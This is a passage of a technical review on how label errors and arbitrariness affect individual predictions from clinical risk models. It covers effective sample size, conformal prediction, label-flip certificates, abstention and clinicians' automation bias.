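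The paper's headline result, 39 correct out of 49, comes from a different model. Experts picked its three features from the five that the algorithm had proposed. Ruiz and colleagues did not test this model's stability. A proper test would be hard because the experts would have to choose again for each of the 1,000 datasets.

The bootstrap can't reveal wrong labels. Ruiz and colleagues counted patients as responders if local laboratories found that a hormone level had returned to normal or fallen by at least half. A small measurement error could put a patient near either limit in the wrong class. Every resampled dataset that included this patient would then include the same wrong label.

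Suppose 1,000 people with identical features have a true risk of 30%, and the hospital misses a fifth of those who become ill. The recorded rate is then about 24%, and 95% of the rebuilt models would predict a risk between 21% and 27%. The true risk lies outside that range, and more data would narrow the range around 24%.

### How many similar patients is a prediction based on?

A standard deviation means little to most patients. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, therefore convert it into a number of people. They ask how many patients with exactly the same features a hospital would need to observe directly to know their risk as precisely as the model does. The observed rate among n such patients has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so:

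effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the predicted risk

If a patient's predicted risk is 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the effective sample size is 0.16/0.0016, or 100 patients.

For linear regression, the effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights of the training labels. In the earlier example of five patients with blood test values from 1 to 5, the weights for a new patient with a value of 4 were 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their squares add up to 0.3, so the effective sample size is about 3.3 patients. For a new patient with a value of 8, far outside the data, it is about 0.4. The calculation doesn't use the labels themselves, so the result would be the same even if every label were wrong.

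Thomassen and colleagues illustrate the measure with 1,214 heart attack patients, 28 of whom arrived at the hospital in shock. In a logistic regression that used age and shock to predict death within 30 days, the effective sample size for those 28 patients ranged from 22 to 56. It would therefore be accurate but misleading to tell a patient in shock that the prediction comes from a study of 1,214 people.

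*Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to other kinds of models, which have no formula for the variance. Ordinary bootstrap resampling greatly overestimated the effective sample size for random forests and underestimated it for neural networks. Redrawing outcomes from the fitted model was more accurate. George and colleagues use a similar method to estimate label-draw variance.

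They then trained five models on 23,034 American heart attack patients. When they tested the models on patients from other countries, all five had an AUC of 0.82 or 0.83, but the effective sample sizes were very different:

| Model | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (regression with a penalty on large coefficients) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
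| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

For a patient with a 7% risk, the standard deviation is half a percentage point when the effective sample size is 2,532 and 13 percentage points when it is 4.

The highest effective sample size for logistic regression is larger than the whole dataset. Values this large occurred only for patients with extremely low predicted risks. A logistic curve is almost flat near zero, so predictions there hardly change from one sample to the next. This stability is reassuring only if the curve has the right shape, because effective sample size assumes that the model is correct.

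### The case for showing uncertainty with each risk

Most medical models give a patient a single risk estimate. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) argues that models should also report how uncertain that estimate is. It compares two models that predict death after a heart attack. The model trained on 500 patients gave one person a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to guide treatment. The model trained on 40,830 patients gave much narrower intervals, but someone who saw only the risk estimates could not tell which model to trust.

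The article also argues that intervals would help health authorities decide whether to endorse a model or ask for more data, and would show which groups a model serves badly. In one study of cancer patients starting chemotherapy, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for others. The patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. A member of one group recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been.

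Riley and colleagues don't recommend telling every patient the uncertainty interval around their risk, because the extra numbers can confuse or worry people. The same interval can also lead patients to different decisions. If the risk of prostate cancer is between 0.1% and 10%, a frail man of 85 may consider it low enough to refuse a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 may want more tests.

One of their arguments is weaker. They describe a man who would have a biopsy if his risk were at least 5%. The original model estimates his risk at 5.1%, but the rebuilt models average 4.7%, and they argue that he should use the average and decline. This would be right if the spread of predictions showed how probable each risk was, as in a Bayesian analysis, but a bootstrap shows how estimates would vary if the original estimate were true. An average of 4.7% therefore suggests that the method tends to underestimate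 his risk by 0.4 percentage points, and the usual correction would raise his estimate to 5.5%.

The case for showing uncertainty doesn't depend on that example, but these intervals mostly describe uncertainty from limited data. For the group whose true risk was 30%, a faithful display of the model's estimate would have shown 24% with an interval from 21% to 27%. Seeing that interval might lead a patient to trust the wrong number more.

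### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each person a set of possible answers instead of one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit Vovk and collaborators with developing it over several decades. Its guarantee holds for any model, good or bad. A common version for a yes/no prediction works like this:

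1. Train a model, leaving out some cases for calibration, say 99.
2. Give each calibration case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the recorded label. A high score means that the label surprised the model.
3. Choose a coverage rate, such as 90%, and find the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. This is the threshold.
4. For a new person, score both possible answers and keep each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

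If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A woman with a predicted risk of 10% gets the set "healthy", and one with a predicted risk of 40% gets "healthy or ill".

The guarantee holds if the new person comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases. The score of her correct answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it falls within the first 90 and her set contains the correct answer.

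Coverage is an average over everyone who might come to the clinic. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, giving everyone the set "healthy" achieves 90% coverage but is wrong for every ill patient. Sets with both answers are always right, so they can also hide errors among the single answers. If 40% of patients get both answers and the rest get one, 90% coverage overall means that one in six of the single answers is wrong.

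Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Patients would rather have a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them, but earlier work had proved that no useful method can offer this without assumptions about the data. When features such as weight take continuous values, almost nobody in the data matches a new patient exactly, so the data can't rule out that people exactly like her respond differently. To guard against every such possibility, a method would have to give infinitely wide ranges on average.

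Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Demanding 99.5% coverage overall achieves this. The failures are then at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of it. But this makes the ranges very wide, and they prove that no method can do much better. Useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups, such as groups of patients who are close to one another on a chosen scale.

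### What wrong calibration labels do to the coverage

The counting argument applies to the recorded labels. If some of those are wrong, 90% of sets for similar patients will contain the label the hospital would have recorded, which may not be the correct one.

Calibrating on noisy labels often makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 photographs, each labeled by about 50 people. They took the majority's label as the truth and calibrated on one person's label for each photograph, about 5% of which were wrong. Coverage of the true labels rose from 90% to about 93%. A good model gives wrong labels low probability, so they get high scores and raise the threshold. If every wrong label scored above the threshold, covering 90 of every 100 labels would mean covering 90 of the 95 correct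 ones, for a true coverage of 94.7%.

Einbinder and colleagues conclude that users can generally leave noisy labels uncorrected, but coverage fell below the target when they simulated labels that wrongly put rare classes in the most common one. They say such errors are not unusual in medicine. Suppose the features carry no information, 190 of 1,000 calibration patients are ill, and the hospital records only half of them as ill. The model gives everyone a risk of 9.5%. The 905 "healthy" labels all have the same low score, so that score becomes the threshold and everyone gets the set "healthy". This matches 90.5% of the records but is true for only 81% of the patients.

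Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, show exactly when coverage is too high or too low. The error in coverage is the average difference, at the chosen threshold, between the share of true labels that the sets contain and the share of recorded labels that they contain. In the last example, it is 81% minus 90.5%, or −9.5 points.

They also study a stricter guarantee, with separate thresholds that give 90% coverage among the ill and among the healthy. This avoids failing every ill patient, but wrong labels can make it very costly. At the Coombe Hospital, 18.5% of women with a recorded diagnosis of gestational diabetes had no confirmed one. Let c be the share of women with diabetes whose set includes "diabetes", and h the same share for healthy women. If errors do not depend on a woman's features, calibration on the records requires:

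0.815c + 0.185h = 0.90

Even if c were 100%, h would have to be 46%, so nearly half of all healthy women would have "diabetes" in their set, however good the model was.

The remedy uses a second equation. Among women without a recorded diagnosis, the share whose set includes "diabetes" is 0.017c + 0.983h. The hospital can measure the share in each equation at any threshold, solve for c, and choose the threshold at which c is 90%. Sesia and colleagues' method builds on this and allows for the limited number of calibration cases. On the same kind of photographs that Einbinder and colleagues used, it gave smaller sets than the standard method and still reached the target.

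More recent work has mostly dealt with simpler noise or cleaned the labels first:

- *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) assumes that a known share of labels has been replaced by random ones. Developers can work out how random labels would score, subtract their contribution, and recover the correct threshold.
- *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the coverage error under the same assumption when the threshold changes as new cases arrive.
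- *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) covers numeric outcomes, for which noise makes the predicted ranges too wide. Its correction works well if the assumed noise level is right. Assuming too little noise leaves the ranges too wide, and assuming too much makes them too narrow.
- *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reports that cleaning reduced the errors in a calibration set from 4.6% to less than 0.9%. The sets became smaller, and coverage stayed above 90%.

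The first three measures need a noise model, as ambiguity does. None of them would be safe to use for a hospital that tends to miss mild cases, because the hospital's errors depend on the patients' features.

### Certificates against label flips

A label-flip certificate is a proof that a person's prediction would stay the same whichever r training labels someone changed. Meyer and colleagues' worst-case ranges can provide one for linear regression. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) introduced certificates for single predictions to protect against attackers, such as spammers who report legitimate emails as spam. Earlier guarantees covered only average performance. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that a guarantee for each individual is better when a model decides who gets a loan or parole.

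Their method adds noise on purpose. Imagine flipping every training label with probability q, training a model, and repeating this for all possible sets of flips. The final prediction is the majority vote of these models. A few extra flips barely change such noisy datasets, so they cannot overturn a large majority. If a share p of the models votes for the winner, the prediction survives any r flips as long as:

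r ≤ ln[4p(1 − p)] / (2(1 − 2q) ln[q/(1 − q)])

With q = 0.4, a prediction that wins 99% of the vote stays the same after up to 19 label flips, and one that wins 90% stays the same after up to 6. For the linear models in the paper, one can calculate a safe bound on the vote without training all these models. However, the added noise reduces accuracy. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the protected classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary one.

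Another method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. Flipping one training label can affect only one model. Suppose 51 models vote on a patient, 40 for "healthy" and 11 for "ill". If 14 models switched from "healthy" to "ill", "healthy" would still win by 26 to 25, but a 15th switch would reverse the result. The prediction therefore stays the same after any 14 label flips.

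This calculation assumes that one flip is always enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead work out how many flips it would take to change each model's vote. If every vote in the example took at least five flips to change, reversing the result would take at least 75, so the prediction would stay the same after 74. With these counts, ten models gave a stronger guarantee on a set of photographs than a thousand models did without them. The typical prediction could withstand up to 26.5% more flips.

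Certificates for different people can't just be added together. Changing two patients' predictions may require different label errors, so a single set of errors may be unable to change both. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) therefore also gives a certificate for a whole test set at once.

Certificates are the only measure in this section that covers wrong labels without a noise model. To use one, a hospital needs only an upper limit on the number of wrong labels. If at most k labels are wrong and flipping any set of up to k labels would leave a prediction unchanged, a model trained on the true labels would have made the same prediction. To show that no other set of k errors would have changed it either, the certificate must cover 2k flips, because getting from the recorded labels to that other set may require undoing k errors and making k different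 ones. For the 1,335 apparent errors in the Coombe records, that would be 2,670 flips, or 7% of the labels, compared with the 2% that could be flipped without changing some of Mohgaonkar and colleagues' predictions.

A certificate does not show that a prediction is correct. A model that predicted "healthy" for every patient, whatever its training data, would have a perfect certificate for each prediction.

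### Is any of these numbers about one person?

A predicted risk of 30% is an estimate of how often the outcome occurs in a group of people who share certain features. Everyone belongs to many such groups, and the rate depends on which one we choose. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It is why models in the earlier clinic with 400 women could give the same woman a risk of 30%, 6% or 10% and all be right. It is also why Barreñada and colleagues deny that anyone has a single true risk.

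*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) instead gives each person their own risk, which may be impossible to observe, and defines a group's risk as the average of its members' risks. A risk of 30% for a group of 100 prisoners could then mean that each has a 30% chance of reoffending, or that 30 are certain to reoffend and 70 are certain not to. Each person's outcome happens only once, so the records can look the same in both cases.

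The meaning of label-draw variance and effective sample size depends on whether outcomes were still open to chance or already settled by unrecorded facts. Both can be read as measures of how much a model would change if the same people lived through the same period again. But if unrecorded facts had already settled each outcome, the model would not change. Redrawn outcomes would then describe other people with the same recorded features. The two measures would still show how precise the model is, but not what else could have happened to the people in the data.

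*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) reviews nine interpretations of probability and distinguishes two ways to connect individuals with groups. One can start with a group's rate and ask what it implies for a member, which requires choosing the group. Or one can start with a forecast for each person and ask how the forecasts relate to outcomes in groups.

In the clinic example, the second approach can narrow down the answer. The age model's 30% forecast is right for older women as a whole but wrong for the 100 with normal blood pressure, of whom only 10 develop the condition. Only the groups' own rates of 50%, 10%, 10% and 2% are right in all four groups. So with enough data and correct labels, a fixed list of features leads to one right figure for each combination of features, though adding a feature can change it.

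Using more features makes the comparison group more relevant to the person but smaller. A model of the 1,214 heart attack patients that used no features would have an effective sample size of 1,214 for everyone. Its prediction for the patients in shock would be very precise but far too low. Adding shock to the model cuts their effective sample size to a few dozen but compares them with more relevant patients. A large effective sample size may therefore just mean that the model leaves out an important feature.

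For this reason, a per-person figure should be reported with the features used to calculate it. Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients how many people of similar age and with similar illnesses a number is effectively based on. A patient might then ask whether any of those people were women. The chance that a label is wrong also depends on which features we consider.

Measures of whether a prediction would change apply more directly to one person than measures of whether it is wrong. The number of label flips that a woman's prediction can withstand, or the share of rebuilt models that contradict it, describes how the training method handles her particular features, and neither measure requires her to have a true risk of her own. But the chance that her prediction is wrong always comes from a group of people like her, and someone has to decide which features make them alike.

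## What should be done with a prediction that may be unreliable?

A hospital that doubts a prediction can withhold it and leave the decision to a doctor, or show it with a warning. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued in *Second opinion needed* that medical models should be able to do both. Developers can also try to improve the prediction by dropping or rechecking doubtful training labels, or by averaging many models.

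### Error and coverage

Researchers call withholding doubtful predictions abstention or selective classification. Coverage is the share of cases that still receive a prediction.

Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, and the hospital sorts them by how certain the model is. The most certain fifth contains 2 errors, and the next four fifths contain 6, 14, 28 and 50. If the hospital withholds the least certain predictions first, it gets:

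| Coverage | Predictions given | Errors among them | Error rate | Correct predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 50 | 6.3% | 150 |
| 60% | 600 | 22 | 3.7% | 322 |
| 40% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 508 |

Withholding a prediction reduces errors only if the person who decides instead is less likely to be wrong than the model. If a doctor decides about the patients whose predictions are withheld and is wrong about 20% of them, withholding 200 predictions replaces 50 errors with 40, and the total falls from 100 to 90. Withholding 400 brings the total to 102, because the model was wrong about only 14% of the second 200. The remaining predictions then have an error rate of 3.7%, but the total number of errors is slightly higher than if no predictions had been withheld.

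Noisy labels also distort how certain a model seems. If a hospital misses 40% of ill patients and does not correct for this, a patient with a true risk r gets a predicted risk of about 0.6r. If the hospital then withholds every prediction between 40% and 60%, it will withhold the prediction for everyone with a true risk above 67% and call everyone else healthy, including people with a true risk of 60%. Label-draw variance would not reveal this problem, because it does not detect missed cases. Developers who know the noise rates should correct for them before choosing which predictions to withhold.

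### Two trials of abstention

Nagaraj and colleagues tested abstention on the shock_mimic data, which record whether intensive-care patients with cardiogenic shock died. They flipped 20% of the positive labels and trained a logistic regression. They then withheld the 40% of its test predictions with the highest ambiguity, and compared this with selecting 40% by predicted probability. Selecting by ambiguity gave 6.6% lower true error and 5.9% lower regret among the remaining patients.

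The paper does not say whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. Elsewhere, it describes a fall in an error rate from 33.2% to 19.4% as a reduction of "over 13%", which is correct only in percentage points. Its trial results are therefore probably in percentage points too.

The comparison gives ambiguity an advantage because ambiguity uses the test patients' noisy labels. About 90% of those labels are right, so comparing predictions with them reveals most of the model's mistakes. The paper describes the other measure as standard predicted probabilities, which need no label, although a formula in one caption could mean the probability of the recorded label, which would also use the noisy labels.

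A much simpler method, withholding every prediction that differed from its noisy label, would also have worked well. On the training cases at the same noise rate, the uncorrected logistic regression's predictions differed from 26.8% of the noisy labels. Its true error was 25.0% and its regret was 10.2%, so by the earlier calculation, wrong predictions that matched their labels made up about 4.2% of all cases. These would have been the only mistakes left among the 73.2% of cases not withheld, giving a true error of about 6% with no retraining. But neither method would work for a new patient, who has no recorded label.

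The second trial avoids this problem by using disagreement between the retrained models and the model in use. Nagaraj and colleagues took 992 experiments on enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate genes, each described by 13 features. They used these to predict which future experiments would succeed, so that a laboratory could skip the others. Using disagreement instead of predicted probability to choose which 20% of experiments to skip raised the hit rate, the share of experiments run that succeeded, by 10.7%.

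The noise model in this trial is doubtful because it treats each experiment's p-value as its false-positive rate. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. If a laboratory calls results significant when p is below 0.05, its false-positive rate is 5% for every experiment without an effect, whatever p-value each one produces. Under the paper's reading, an experiment with a p-value of 0.6 would have a 60% false-positive rate, which breaks the paper's assumption that a flip is less than 50% likely. The model also leaves out real effects that an experiment failed to detect.

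The dataset has no separate true labels, so the hit rate presumably counts experiments with significant results, not confirmed enhancers. If the test sample was a fifth of the data, as in the clinical experiments, it had about 200 cases, few enough that chance could easily move a hit rate by 4 points. The trial suggests that disagreement can be useful without a recorded label, but it is weak evidence of how useful.

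### Effects on different groups

Abstention can lower the average error rate while making the remaining predictions worse for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails for patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need a diagnosis.

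Suppose the model is wrong about 60 of 100 such patients. Its predictions are certain for 50 of those 60, but for only 20 of the 40 it gets right. Withholding the uncertain predictions leaves 50 errors among 70 patients, so the error rate rises from 60% to 71%.

Average accuracy rose in all five collections as coverage fell. The group with the lowest accuracy fared differently:

- In a set of celebrity photographs, its accuracy fell.
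- In three collections, including the X-rays, its accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- In a set of sentence pairs, halving the coverage raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues also trained models to perform about equally well in every group when making predictions for everyone. Withholding some of the models' predictions then improved accuracy for all groups. This method requires developers to know each person's group during training.

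Label noise can widen the gap if it affects one group more than another. Suppose a hospital misses half of the ill patients in one group and none in another, and the model can tell the groups apart. For two patients with a true risk of 50%, one from each group, the model would predict 25% for the first and 50% for the second. If the hospital withheld predictions between 40% and 60%, it would send the second patient to a doctor and tell the first that she is healthy.

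In other settings, having a prediction withheld is a disadvantage. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider loan applicants from groups with little credit history, whose predictions are often uncertain. If the model abstained when uncertain, these applicants would more often wait for a manual review, and the result would depend on which loan officer they got. Like the model, the officer cannot know whether an applicant will repay.

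Sargeant and colleagues argue that this two-track process risks unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. They consider it legally safer to show every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a yellow flag, though they think flags carry some legal risk too. They offer a legal analysis and leave open whether flags would improve decisions.

### Dropping doubtful labels

In their remaining trial, Nagaraj and colleagues used ambiguity to clean training data. They flipped 40% of the positive labels in shock_mimic, dropped the 20% of training cases with the highest ambiguity and trained a logistic regression on the rest. Its error on correctly labeled test cases was 14.9% (again, probably percentage points) lower than that of a model trained after dropping cases by predicted probability.

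Predicted probability is a poor guide for this kind of noise. A model that fits these labels well gives a positive label a probability of 0.6r, which is never above 60%, so a negative label always gets at least 40%. Any label with a lower probability must therefore be positive, and in this trial every positive label is correct. Take two patients:

| True risk | Recorded label | Chance that the label is wrong | Probability the model gives the label | Approximate ambiguity |
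|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ill | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| 95% | Healthy | 88% | 43% | 71% |

Developers who drop patients by predicted probability would remove the first patient, whose label is certainly right, before the second. Dropping by ambiguity puts these two in the right order, but it would first remove some correct positive labels that have an ambiguity of 100%. Developers would do better to keep all the positive labels.

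Noise-corrected training would have been a fairer comparison because it uses the same noise rates. On the same dataset's training cases, it cut the true error by about 15 points without dropping anyone. The trial therefore gives little reason to prefer cleaning to correction.

Developers can let a network abstain from learning some cases instead of dropping them in advance. *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) builds on a method that adds an extra output for "abstain". During training, the network can use this output, at a penalty, instead of memorizing a label that does not fit. One version bases the penalty on an estimate of how noisy the labels are.

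### Rechecking labels

Dropping a case loses the patient's features as well as the label. Rechecking the label keeps the features and can lower regret, but the checker may also be wrong. Replacing a label improves the data only if the checker's error rate is lower than the chance that the original label is wrong.

Suppose a doctor is wrong about 5% of the records they recheck. In the earlier example of a hospital that misses 10% of ill patients, 1.1% of negative labels are wrong. If the doctor rechecked 100 negative labels at random, they would correct about one error and introduce about five. But among patients with negative labels whose symptoms suggest a 90% risk, 47% of the labels are wrong, so rechecking 100 of those would reduce the errors from about 47 to about 5. A hospital that wants to correct labels should therefore start with the most doubtful ones, although it still needs a random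 sample to estimate its noise rates.

Second and third opinions reduce errors by a larger proportion when the case is easy. If three doctors are each wrong 5% of the time and err independently, their majority is wrong in 0.7% of cases. If each is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong in 22%.

The cases with the least certain predictions may also be the ones that people label worst. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) studied this problem in uncertainty sampling, which asks people to label the cases closest to the model's cut-off. Uy used public data on breast tumors, banknotes and telescope signals. Each run started with 20 correctly labeled cases and added five at a time, chosen either by uncertainty or at random, until there were 120. Uy did 100 runs for each dataset and setting, with up to 30% of the new labels wrong. Errors were either equally likely for every new label or more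 common in hard cases.

The main measure was balanced accuracy (the average of the two classes' accuracies) over the whole run. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random choice by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. In the breast tumor data, errors concentrated in hard cases reduced this advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than evenly spread errors did at six of the eight noise rates. The other two datasets showed no clear difference between the two kinds of error. On average, uncertainty sampling did no worse than random choice in any dataset, even with 30% noise.

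Uy also found no reliable evidence that errors in hard cases do more damage than the same number of errors elsewhere, and in the telescope data they did less damage at two noise rates. However, the errors were simulated, and no case had more than a 45% chance of a wrong label. Real labelers may mislabel the hardest cases more often than that, and they may all make the same mistake.

In the telescope data, whether uncertainty sampling helped depended on the measure. With correct labels, it improved the final balanced accuracy by 1.1 points. But when Uy set the cut-off so that at most 1% of background events passed as signals, the model trained this way found 3.2 points fewer of the real signals. A hospital that can tolerate few false alarms should check for a similar loss before adopting the method.

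Uy recommends repeated labeling or expert review for uncertain cases. This works if a careful expert can find a clear answer. If the features leave a patient's risk near 50%, another label from a similar patient does little to show which prediction is better. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes how methods that choose which cases to label can request too many labels for such cases, and proves that letting the model abstain on them can avoid this.

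### Averaging many models

Averaging the predictions of many models reduces the part of the variation that differs between them. If each of m models has a prediction with variance v, and any two predictions have a correlation of c, then:

variance of the average = cv + (1 − c)v/m

With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 models lowers the standard deviation to 7.1 points. Adding more models barely lowers it further, because the first term does not depend on m.

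Averaging the predictions of several networks is a good way to reduce differences caused by the random seed. Two hospitals that each averaged 50 networks would give the same patient different diagnoses less often than if each used one. But if wrong labels cause all the networks to make the same mistake, the average will still contain it.

Developers can instead average the predictions of models trained on different plausible corrections of the labels. If the assumed noise rates are right for each kind of patient, averaging can remove the systematic error caused by missed cases. Nagaraj and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind, but use their own retrained models to measure uncertainty rather than to make predictions.

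The average of the retrained models still depends on which cases the hospital happened to miss. For example, the earlier group of 25 similar people has a true risk of 55%. If a hospital that misses a fifth of ill patients recorded only 8 of the 25 as ill, about three-quarters of the retrained models would predict "no", and so would their average. Training a thousand more models on corrections of the same records would not change this.

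### Do arbitrary scores change decisions?

When a person makes the final decision, a different prediction may not change the outcome. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), using the 2022 admissions season at a selective American university. They built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models' AUCs on earlier applicants were 0.87 and 0.88.

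Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers chose at random which model's score to show, and the officers did not know which model it came from. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was 1.5 points.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, officers admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score they saw and 4.0% of those whose lower score they saw. The difference is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores, though one would expect it to if officers relied heavily on them. Among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

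Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the admission rate was 4%, so one extra point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment therefore shows that the officers did not simply follow the score, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants.

The study also cannot show whether officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score led to automatic admission or rejection. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters to consider. Lee and colleagues mention research in Virginia in which judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, so the result may not hold where scores have more influence. The two models also differed in the years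 of their training data, not in their label errors.

Radiologists seem easier to sway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

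*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern for brain scans on which an AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. The study had only nine readers, so this contrast is tentative. An arbitrary error is therefore more likely to reach a patient when the person checking the prediction is inexperienced or has little else to rely on.

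### How clinicians respond to displayed doubt

A warning might help such readers, but there is little evidence on this. In their review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found only two studies on the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI's reported certainty was high. In the other, explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

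High certainty is especially dangerous with noisy labels, because a model that has learned from many missed cases can be very certain and wrong. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a small study in which experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining why the model was uncertain lowered their confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores, but the paper reports no such improvement for those with low scores.

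Showing a model's uncertainty can also raise trust in the AI. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians assessed a model's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they also saw its uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their time per review fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still caught the bad outlines, which neither trust nor speed measures.

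The best way to show a prediction's uncertainty is also unclear. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that there is no settled account of how people should use a set of possible answers, such as "healthy or ill". The University of California, San Francisco has registered a trial, with 100 planned participants, to test whether showing a 95% confidence interval changes diagnostic accuracy.

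Clinicians' preferences depend on why a prediction is uncertain. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked them what an AI prescribing system should show when it passes a case to them. When the uncertainty came from chance in the outcome, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the AI to abstain. When it came from gaps in the model's knowledge, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted the AI to abstain. These preferences do not show which display leads to better treatment.

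*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured what clinicians do when an AI abstains. The study recruited 259 clinicians to treat patients in written cases based on real people with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition.

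Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see either all of its predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The withheld predictions included every wrong one, and about 11% of them were correct. For the conditions on which the AI was wrong or abstained, the results were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
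|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions that had a prediction.

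Studies that simulate abstention usually assume that doctors decide as they would without any AI, as in the example of 1,000 patients. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption can overstate the benefit of abstention. Their test also favored abstention by using the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A hospital with noisy labels would have to rely on an estimate and would still show doctors some wrong predictions.

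Experience with such tools may reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had never used one in practice, the share of needed treatments they missed was 13 percentage points higher when the AI abstained than when they worked without it. Among those who had used one, it was 2 points higher. The researchers did not design the study to compare these groups, which also differed in age, sex and profession. They suggest that training clinicians to keep considering the conditions for which the AI withholds a prediction could help.

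## Is an arbitrary error worse for the person than a predictable one?

Suppose a clinic offers a preventive drug to everyone its model predicts will develop a disease. The model predicts that one woman will stay healthy, so the clinic does not offer her the drug, and she falls ill. If the clinic's recording errors had fallen on other patients' records, which was just as likely, the model would have predicted her disease and she would have received the drug.

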